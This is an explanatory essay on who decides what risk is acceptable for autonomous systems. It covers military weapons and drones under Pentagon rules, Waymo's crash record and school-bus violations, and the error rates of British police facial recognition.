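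Since 2012 the directive has also required weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond, but an officer looking for one vehicle in a town usually has time to check.

Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions and look for unanticipated behaviour. When the software changes, they must confirm that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests.

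The guidebook is advisory, and it recommends applying the directive's principles to unarmed autonomous systems too. It advises testers to judge an AI component mainly by its performance, but a complete autonomous system by how well it works in its mission. For example, a program that correctly recognises 95% of lorries might be good enough to count traffic but far too unreliable to choose which vehicles to bomb.

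The Department of Defense acknowledges in the guidebook that requirements are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and that nobody knows how some AI components will perform in situations outside the tests. When no user controls the machine, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the people who design, develop and test it. The official who approves a weapon therefore depends on those people to tell her what they could not find out.

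### A probe, a spy drone and an armed drone

The authority view explains why three machines might need to respond differently to the same event, such as losing radio contact.

On a planetary probe, the main thing at risk is the machine. A rover on Mars that loses contact with Earth should normally stop and wait, since stopping endangers nobody. But a radio signal can take over 20 minutes to arrive, while a landing takes about seven, so the probe has to land without help. The mission's managers can't use a limit on deaths to decide how much risk to take, because there are no people there. They have to weigh what they would learn against what they would lose. They might refuse a 1 in 20 chance of losing the rover in its first week but accept the same chance after five years, when it has done most of its work and a promising rock lies just beyond a patch of soft sand.

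An unarmed reconnaissance drone may be cheap enough to lose, but having it detected could be much worse, because that might tell the enemy where an army plans to cross a river. A civilian drone that loses contact often flies straight home, which is sensible for a delivery company. A reconnaissance drone that did so could lead the enemy to the soldiers who launched it, so its commander might prefer it to continue in silence, or even to ditch in a lake.

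Under the severity table, an accident that destroyed a $1 billion probe would count as Catastrophic on cost alone, the same category as a death. An accident that destroyed a $50,000 drone would be Negligible, so even frequent crashes would be only a Medium risk if they hurt nobody. The table does not account for giving away the river crossing, so the commander has to weigh that separately.

An armed drone that loses contact also raises a legal question, because it must not attack unless the attack would still be lawful. Two principles of the law of war are particularly important here. Under *distinction*, forces must tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and may direct attacks only at military targets. Under *proportionality*, they must not attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military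 advantage they anticipate. Both principles appear in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the addition but accepts both principles.

Suppose the drone finds an enemy ammunition truck. Attacking it on an empty road would satisfy both distinction and proportionality. If the truck parks beside civilians queuing outside a bakery, it is still a military target, so distinction does not rule out the attack, but proportionality may. Whether it does could depend on whether the ammunition is for an assault that night or for a depot far from the fighting.

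A camera can show how many people are in the queue, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which may have changed since the drone took off. The authority view is strongest here because proportionality requires a judgement about the mission that someone in command is best placed to make.

### Writing the limits into the order

A commander who must make that judgement before the machine leaves needs a way to set limits on what it may do. Engineers at the US Naval Postgraduate School write these limits into the mission order. A limit can restrict where the vehicle goes or require a person's permission before the next step. The approach copies how naval commanders give orders to crews who will be out of contact.

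They divide the mission into goals, each of which can end in three ways. The vehicle succeeds, it fails, or it is about to break a limit. The order says what to do next in each case. One of their examples, for an underwater vehicle, can be paraphrased like this:

*Search Area A. Stay at least 1,000 metres from the shipping lane or at least 20 metres deep. If the search succeeds, take a sample. If it fails, search Area B. If you are about to break a limit, go to Area C and meet the second vehicle.*

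Other limits apply throughout the mission. For example, the safety equipment must work and the vehicle's position estimate must be accurate enough. The engineers also set time limits on individual tasks, so that a search that runs too long counts as a failure and the vehicle moves on.

The third outcome is useful because breaking a limit is different from failing. A vehicle that finds nothing in Area A can reasonably try Area B, but one that can no longer determine its position should not, because it might enter the shipping lane.

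The top level of an order must not contain loops, so a person can rehearse every path through it before launch. This mission has five goals, each with three possible outcomes, so it has at most 243 (3⁵) paths. An officer could check them in an afternoon and then take responsibility for an order she understands. She cannot rehearse every detailed step of a search beforehand, because the steps depend on what the vehicle encounters.

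The group has tested its control software at sea on two small robot submarines, but it has tested the third outcome only in simulation. The method also depends on the vehicle being able to tell when it is about to break a limit. A rule to stay 1,000 metres from other vessels does not protect a wooden fishing boat that the sonar misses, and a machine ordered to attack only enemy fighters must be able to recognise them.

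### What people accepted in 2007

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reports an early survey of opinion on battlefield robots, which Moshkina and Arkin ran at Georgia Tech with US Army funding. By October 2007 they had 430 usable responses. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and 116 had none of the three.

The survey asked whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot in various roles. It specified that the autonomous robot would follow the same rules of engagement as a soldier. The figures are the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed.

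| | Human soldier | Robot a soldier controls | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average of six roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Average of situations involving the taking of life | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Autonomy had little effect on whether people accepted robots for reconnaissance, but a large effect for crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people were less willing to accept robots that might use force on non-combatants. This supports the idea that acceptability depends on the mission as well as the machine.

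Respondents also wanted people to answer for a robot's mistakes. If an autonomous robot killed someone in error, 77% would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71% the designer, 58% politicians and only 41% the robot itself. But 59% thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, so they did not want commanders to have final authority.

These results are weak evidence of public opinion today, or even in 2007. The respondents chose to take part, and more than half were roboticists, many of whom had heard about the survey through conferences and professional magazines. Moshkina and Arkin found that many of the people who quit the survey did so when the questions about acceptable uses began, and they suspect that the subject made people uncomfortable. If so, the survey probably overstates how many people accepted these robots.

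### Answering for a machine nobody fully understands

A person's signed approval may mean little if they cannot predict what the machine will do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the military use of lethal robots is inherently unethical because nobody can hold a robot accountable. Ronald Arkin, who co-wrote the survey, accepts that premise but argues that it would be unethical not to use a robot if it made lethal decisions more reliably than a human.

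Arkin's argument has force if the reliability is real, since civilians would rather survive than have someone held accountable for their deaths. But someone has to establish that reliability, and the guidebook's admissions about untested situations suggest this will be difficult.

The Naval Postgraduate School group would make the person who deploys a lethal robot liable for what it does, even if she did not foresee it. This gives commanders a good reason to refuse machines they don't understand, but the rule would be harsh on an officer who relied on a false test report. The group would also hold the manufacturer or programmer responsible for a flawed design. A workable version probably needs several named people, each responsible for the part she could have checked.

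### How much a mission can justify

The definition of acceptable risk in MIL-STD-882E is also circular. If acceptable risk is whatever the authority will accept, the authority can never accept too much. A general who badly wants an operation to go ahead may overrate its importance and judge almost any risk worth taking.

The procedure offers some protection. Graver risks go to more senior officials, who are less attached to any one project and know that the record will outlast their time in office. But these officials all work for the same department, and secrecy may keep the record from anyone outside it. The protection would be stronger if a court or a parliamentary committee could also see the record.

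Robots may make the problem worse by making a mission less politically risky for the people who order it. In the Georgia Tech survey, 69% thought that using robots would make wars easier to start. A president who would lose only drones has less reason to ask whether an operation is necessary than one who would have to explain soldiers' deaths, even if just as many people die on the other side.

The law addresses part of this objection. A commander may not deliberately attack civilians, even if she believes it would shorten the war and save lives overall. MIL-STD-882E does not override applicable laws and regulations unless a project has obtained a specific exemption, and no Pentagon official can grant an exemption from the legal principle of distinction. The authority view therefore works only within limits set by norms.

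Defenders of the view can accept this and still hold that the accountable authority should make the decisions the law leaves open, including what counts as excessive harm under proportionality. Two commanders could disagree in good faith about the truck by the bakery. Requiring them to record their reasons would at least let others judge whether they had considered the queue.

Governments disagree on whether autonomous weapons need new law. They have discussed this at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, but the forum works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. In 2023 the US State Department issued a political declaration on military AI that calls for a responsible chain of command, users who understand the limits of their systems, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The Department of Defense counted 58 countries that had endorsed the declaration,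 including Britain, France and Japan, but not Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

### Accepting a risk on someone else's behalf

The official who accepts a risk is seldom exposed to it. A program executive officer can accept the Serious risk from the driverless truck while working in an office thousands of miles from the road where the truck will drive.

For soldiers, requiring a user representative to agree to Serious and High risks is a reasonable reply. During a test, this representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed, so somebody with a duty to them can refuse. The soldiers themselves aren't asked, but they have joined an organisation that may lawfully order them into danger.

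None of this helps a family living beside the road, because none of the 2023 changes that Hales lists gives civilians a representative who must agree to the risk. In peacetime, if their own government approved a dangerous truck, the family could complain to it or vote against it. They can do neither if a foreign army sends the truck, and the official who accepted the risk answers to people who will never use that road.

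## Public roads: whether fewer crashes overall is enough

A child getting off a school bus in Austin, Texas, is in a similar position to the family beside the supply road. She never agreed to share the street with driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs the taxis, can argue that they make her safer because they crash much less often than human drivers. But her school district can object that the taxis have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal in every US state.

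Both claims seem true, but people disagree about what follows from them. Someone who cares only about total harm will treat a violation that hurt nobody as a fault to repair, not a reason to take the cars off the road. Others think some violations are unacceptable however low the total harm, especially when they endanger children and continue after the company says it has fixed the problem.

### What the crash figures show

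Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. By June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles in five urban areas, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
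| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because the federal road-safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

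Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for these differences. Its totals imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and about three serious crashes instead of 58. If the human rates are exact, these counts give approximate 95% intervals of 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious ones. The second range is wider because it is based on so few crashes. Neither range allows for error in the adjustment for unreported crashes.

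The figures provide little evidence about deaths alone. At the American rate that Koopman and Widen cite, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to the regulator, and it discloses which reports it counted. Its researchers also published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reports in that version that crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than with human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

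The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found in its own study that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The result also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

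The 68% figure is lower than Waymo's 82% mostly because the two studies count different things. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's.

Waymo's cars have fewer injury claims than human drivers, and very little of the difference is due to their being newer and having safety features such as automatic brakes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of the latest models.

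These results apply only to the places where Waymo drives. Analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). On those roads, the evidence that the cars injure fewer people per mile is strong, and critics would do better to accept it and focus on other objections.

### Driving past the school bus

A stopped American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait until the bus driver retracts it. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus. *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that Waymo told ConsumerAffairs the car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible and had kept a safe distance from the children.

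The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October. By then Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought other such incidents had probably occurred.

By 20 November, the Austin school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, one car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. A district spokesman told CBS News that the company refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*,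 2025).

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 vehicles. It had already updated all of them between 5 and 17 November, so no car had to go to a workshop. Its account of the fault appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. The software checked whether the car was in the way of a priority vehicle, a category that includes public buses and school buses.
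3. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus or to another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to get out of the way.

Moving aside for a bus is usually right, but the software gave this norm priority over a more important one. A ranked rulebook is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The update gives waiting for the school bus priority over moving aside.

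This fault probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. The district said five violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reported that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, though.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test in early December. Further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought the Austin total to 24. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

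Waymo said that its cars had improved materially since the update and had twelve times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had also claimed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violation on 12 January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, used video to reconstruct the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

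Just before 8 a.m., a bus stopped on a four-lane Austin street to pick up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth human driver went past. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. The driver behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

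The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed stopped. It moved because it was given a false report about the bus, so a better ranking of norms would not have prevented the violation. The company is still responsible, since it chose to let someone in another state overrule a car that had stopped correctly. It could require a second opinion before a car moves off from anything that might be a school bus, which would delay the car by perhaps half a minute.

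The five human drivers also broke the law, without asking anyone, which counts against the view that the violations show people drive better.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to a statement printed in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

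NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Some of the later violations may resemble the one in January, where new software would have made no difference unless it also changed how the cars use remote advice.

### The child in Santa Monica

No child was hurt in the school bus incidents that Waymo described in its recall report. But a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The NTSB published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

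The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the car in front, into the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A car travelling at 17 mph covers that distance in under two seconds. The NTSB hasn't said how fast the car was going inside that zone and hasn't yet determined the cause of the crash.

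Waymo says its car slowed to under 6 mph before impact and that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. As the earlier school example showed, that comparison leaves out whether a careful and competent driver would already have been going more slowly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's inquiry, raises this issue by asking whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby.

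The crash counts as one injury in Waymo's statistics, whether or not a careful driver would have avoided it.

### Conditions beyond the total

Koopman and Widen agree that driverless cars should reduce total harm, but they don't think this is enough. They also want manufacturers to avoid negligent driving, follow the industry's safety standards, and correct dangerous patterns of behaviour that would justify a recall even in a fleet with a good overall record. They say manufacturers should not shift risk onto vulnerable people and should address other questions of ethics and fairness.

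*Risk transfer*, a shift of harm from one group to another, can happen even when total harm falls. Suppose a large region replaces all its human drivers with driverless cars that avoid the crashes caused by drunk or distracted driving but are bad at predicting what small children will do.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 45 | 20 |
| Adults on foot or on bicycles | 50 | 25 |
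| Children on foot | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Total deaths fall by 40%, so the cars pass a test of positive risk balance. But three times as many children die.

A defender of the total could point out that 50 fewer adults die, and that their lives matter as much as those of the ten additional children who die. Counting years of life instead of deaths doesn't reverse the result. If each child loses 70 years and each adult 40, the change still saves 2,000 years and loses 700. A parent who objects to the new cars therefore needs an argument about fairness. She could say that the children bear the extra risk while the benefits go to other people, and that the manufacturer should have trained the software to handle children before it sold the cars.

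This is a good argument if the manufacturer could have made the software safer for children. If nobody knows how to do that, keeping human drivers means accepting 40 more deaths a year to avoid an unfair distribution of risk, and many people would hesitate to accept that. The condition is easier to defend as a duty to find and correct such transfers of risk than as a ban on every car that causes one. Britain's draft principles allow this approach, since they rule out only a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

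There is little sign that Waymo's cars shift risk onto pedestrians. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. But its crash categories don't separate children from adults. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica crash was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. Two contacts are too few to show whether children have benefited as much as adults.

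Drivers who follow Waymo's cars seem to have gained less than other road users. Rear-end injury crashes are only 48% less frequent than with human drivers, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, according to Collision Repair Mag. If that holds for injury crashes too, other drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars about as often as they run into the back of each other's. The average therefore hides large differences, although this is not the doubling that Koopman and Widen worried about.

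The school bus violations fail at least two of Koopman and Widen's conditions. A human driver who passed a stopped school bus without an excuse would ordinarily be negligent, and American regulators regard the pattern as grounds for a recall, even though nobody was hurt. NHTSA did not ask whether Waymo's good record at intersections made up for the violations.

### What delay would cost

Defenders of driverless cars reply that keeping a safer system off the road also injures people, though nobody can identify the victims. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of US state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

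According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If Waymo stopped all its cars for a week in which they would have driven two million miles, and human drivers made the same journeys, there would be roughly six more injury crashes. This is a strong reason not to ban the fleet over the school buses.

A lower overall crash rate is a much weaker reason not to insist on a repair than it is to let the cars keep driving. Waymo could have kept its cars on the road while it changed the software, tightened its checks on remote assistants, or sent cars along streets without bus stops.

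Austin's school district asked for something between a ban and a repair. It wanted Waymo's cars to stop operating only during school bus hours. Suppose Waymo drove 300,000 miles a week in Austin, a third of them in those hours. By Waymo's own figures for the city, having humans drive those miles instead would lead to about one extra injury crash every four weeks. The pause would have prevented about six violations over the same four weeks, since the cars were illegally passing school buses about 1.5 times a week at the time, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The pause would therefore have reduced the number of injuries only if at least one in six of those violations would have hurt somebody.

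The true risk per violation was probably lower than that. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 33 violations by January without a collision, which would have been unlikely if the chance of a collision per violation had been above about one in 11. Waymo's refusal was defensible if judged only by the number of injuries.

But the calculation treats all injuries as equal. Most injury crashes are minor, and a car that hits a child crossing in front of a bus could easily kill her. The calculation also assumes that every passenger would have travelled by car anyway. And Waymo accepted a limited pause elsewhere in 2026, when it restricted freeway driving while it fixed a problem at roadworks, according to an NHTSA recall report (2026). The district could fairly ask why children at a bus stop did not justify the same caution.

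### How safe people want the cars to be

Waymo already meets the standard of fewer crashes overall, but surveys suggest that the public wants much more than a slight improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about self-driving vehicles and others about human-driven ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

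Waymo reports that its cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would meet the lower standard if that standard applied to injuries. On the IIHS count of all crashes that people typically report to the police, the cars have about three times fewer, which would not meet it. Both reductions are far short of a hundredfold improvement.

Opinion polls also show limited support for autonomous vehicles. In California, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, only 33% of voters view them favourably, and nearly 80% would require a human safety operator in driverless trucks and delivery vehicles. These answers may reflect a dislike of the technology as much as a considered view of risk. Liu, Yang and Xu asked about the overall level of risk, so we can't infer from their results whether someone who accepts a car that is five times as safe would still accept it after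 seeing it illegally pass a school bus. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same crash rate but telling only half of them about the violations.

### Counting the buses that cars did stop for

Waymo claims to be better than human drivers around school buses, and the Austin school district implies that it is worse. Neither has published the figures needed to tell which is right.

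Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles that illegally passed its school buses, including 24 to Waymo. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's share looked like "a small drop in the bucket" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). But he added that about 98% of those who received one citation in the first semester did not receive a second.

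That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo. A fleet that covers two million miles a week drives as far as 8,000 people who each cover 250, so a second citation is much more likely even if every car drives well. Pickford's point works better as a comment on learning. Most people apparently change their behaviour after one fine, and a company that can correct every car at once should do at least as well.

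Waymo received about one in 300 of the citations. Whether its cars broke the law less often than human drivers did depends on whether they made up more than one in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The cameras, as they are used now, don't show that share because they send in footage only when they detect a likely violation and don't count the drivers who waited.

For a fair comparison, the district could randomly sample bus stops from the full video and count how many vehicles had a duty to stop and how many did. Waymo could do the same with its cars' recordings. Suppose human drivers pass one bus in every 200 they meet. If Waymo's cars had 12,000 encounters in Austin, 24 violations would be one in 500, well below the human rate. With 4,000 encounters, the rate would be one in 167, which is worse than the human rate.

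The same count would show whether the repair worked. To be 95% confident that its cars now pass fewer than one bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. It says its cars meet thousands of school buses every week, so it could collect this evidence quickly. "No citations since March" is weaker evidence, because a car can receive a citation only if a camera or a police officer sees the violation. NHTSA may already hold some of the missing numbers. However, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing, reports that the total number of incidents is marked confidential.

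A violation rate below the human average would satisfy people who compare Waymo with the drivers actually on the road, but not those who compare it with a careful driver, who doesn't knowingly pass a stopped school bus. For the second group, the figures should also separate violations where the lights were hidden from those where the car, or the assistant in Michigan, could see them clearly.

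## Surveillance: who sets the tolerable error rate, and whether accuracy settles the matter

A robotaxi that cannot tell whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus can make two kinds of error. It can wait needlessly behind an ordinary bus, which is a *false alarm*, or drive past a school bus while children are crossing, which is a *miss*. Every detector makes both errors, and an operator can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Most people would want the taxi to err towards false alarms. They may feel differently about police cameras that search a crowd for wanted people, because a false alarm there can lead officers to stop an innocent person.

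### One detector in two places

Suppose an engineer installs the same camera and recognition software in a car, to detect pedestrians, and outside a railway station, to detect people the police want to arrest. In both places the software estimates the probability, *p*, that its target is present. Someone has to decide how high *p* must be before the car brakes or an officer steps in.

Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the system acts, it makes a mistake only when the target is absent, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

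p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The costs in this table are illustrative. Only the ratio within each row matters.

| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 (brakes for nobody) | 1,000 (hits a pedestrian) | 0.001 |
| Police | 10 (stops the wrong person) | 1 (lets a wanted person walk by) | 0.91 |

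If the software puts *p* at 0.3, the car should brake and the officer should let the person walk on.

People who accept the formula can still disagree about the costs. If the wanted man is likely to kill somebody, they might set the cost of a miss at 1,000 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold for a stop to about 0.01. Officers could then stop 99 innocent people for every dangerous one and still be following the formula. Someone who finds that intolerable can assign a higher cost to each wrongful stop, or she can appeal to a norm instead of a cost and hold that the police owe everyone they stop a good reason, whatever the total cost.

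The formula also allows for only two options, but police officers have more. They can compare two photographs, which takes almost no effort, then ask the person's name, and make an arrest only if the answers fit. Each step has different consequences and so its own threshold. An alert may be strong enough to justify comparing photographs but far too weak to justify an arrest.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

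The value of *p* depends on how rare the target is as well as on the software. If *b* is the share of passers-by who are on the police *watchlist*, *d* is the share of those people the software detects, and *f* is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, then

Share of alerts that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose, again for illustration, that one face in 10,000 is on the watchlist, so a crowd of a million contains 100 such people. Software with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate would give 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A vendor could truthfully say that the software wrongly flags only one in 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist, but officers who acted on every alert would approach the wrong person about eleven times out of twelve.

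If the engineer cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01%, the software raises 100 false alerts, and about 47% of all its alerts are correct. That is much better but still well below the 0.91 in the table. To reach 0.91 in this crowd, the software could wrongly flag only about nine people in the million.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

In *live facial recognition*, software compares the faces of people passing a police camera with a watchlist. It gives each pair of faces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and alerts officers when the score reaches a threshold. An officer then checks the match before anyone takes action. The chance that a match is correct depends on who is in the crowd as well as on the score, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance.

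The best-documented results come from London's Metropolitan Police. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and the false alarm rate was 0.0003%. The share of correct alerts, over 99%, was far higher than in the illustrative figures, mainly because the false alarm rate was hundreds of times lower. In April 2026, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gave a similar figure of 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces.

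A railway trial shows how much the share of alerts that are wrong depends on the crowd. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the figures laughable. But one false alert is about what we would expect in a crowd that size at the Met's false alert rate. The software may have been just as reliable as on London's streets, but because it found nobody on the watchlist, its only alert was wrong.

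The number of people police scan for each arrest also varies widely. The Croydon figures below cover a six-month pilot with cameras on street furniture and come from Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Hampshire and Suffolk figures come from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

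| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 deployments | 406,001 | 26 | About 15,600 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | About 20,600 |

The comparison is rough because the forces used different watchlists. It also overstates the cameras' contribution in Suffolk, where officers made two of the four arrests during a deployment that produced no alerts.

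A correct alert often doesn't lead to an arrest. The Met made 962 arrests from 2,067 correct alerts. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, according to the Home Office, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops would still count as successes in an accuracy figure. Police can defend them as part of supervising dangerous people, but someone has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to scan a carnival crowd.

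### A man mistaken for his brother

A police stop can be serious even without an arrest. The headline of the BBC's article on the Met's own annual report, *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, gives the force's main defence. In February 2024 the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother. Biometric Update reports that officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints. The software's mistake was understandable, but the officers had Thompson in front of them and could have cleared it up sooner.

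Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's report involved Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, but if a quarter were, only about once in 2,400 samples. Software is also more likely to confuse two people of the same ethnic group, so a watchlist with many Black people on it creates more opportunities to misidentify Black passers-by.

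In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police use for live facial recognition. It found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. NPL now recommends 0.64, but police forces can choose a lower setting, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The 2023 result may not hold at settings below 0.6.

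### Searching old pictures

*Retrospective facial recognition* starts with a picture of a suspect, for example from a shop's security camera, and searches a database of people police have held in custody. British police now make more than 300,000 such searches a year.

NPL tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. When the person was in the database, the software found the right face more than 99% of the time at the setting police used. However, Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports statistically significant differences by sex, skin colour and age at a threshold of 0.8. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that when the person was not in the database, the software still returned a match (a false positive) in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for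 Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

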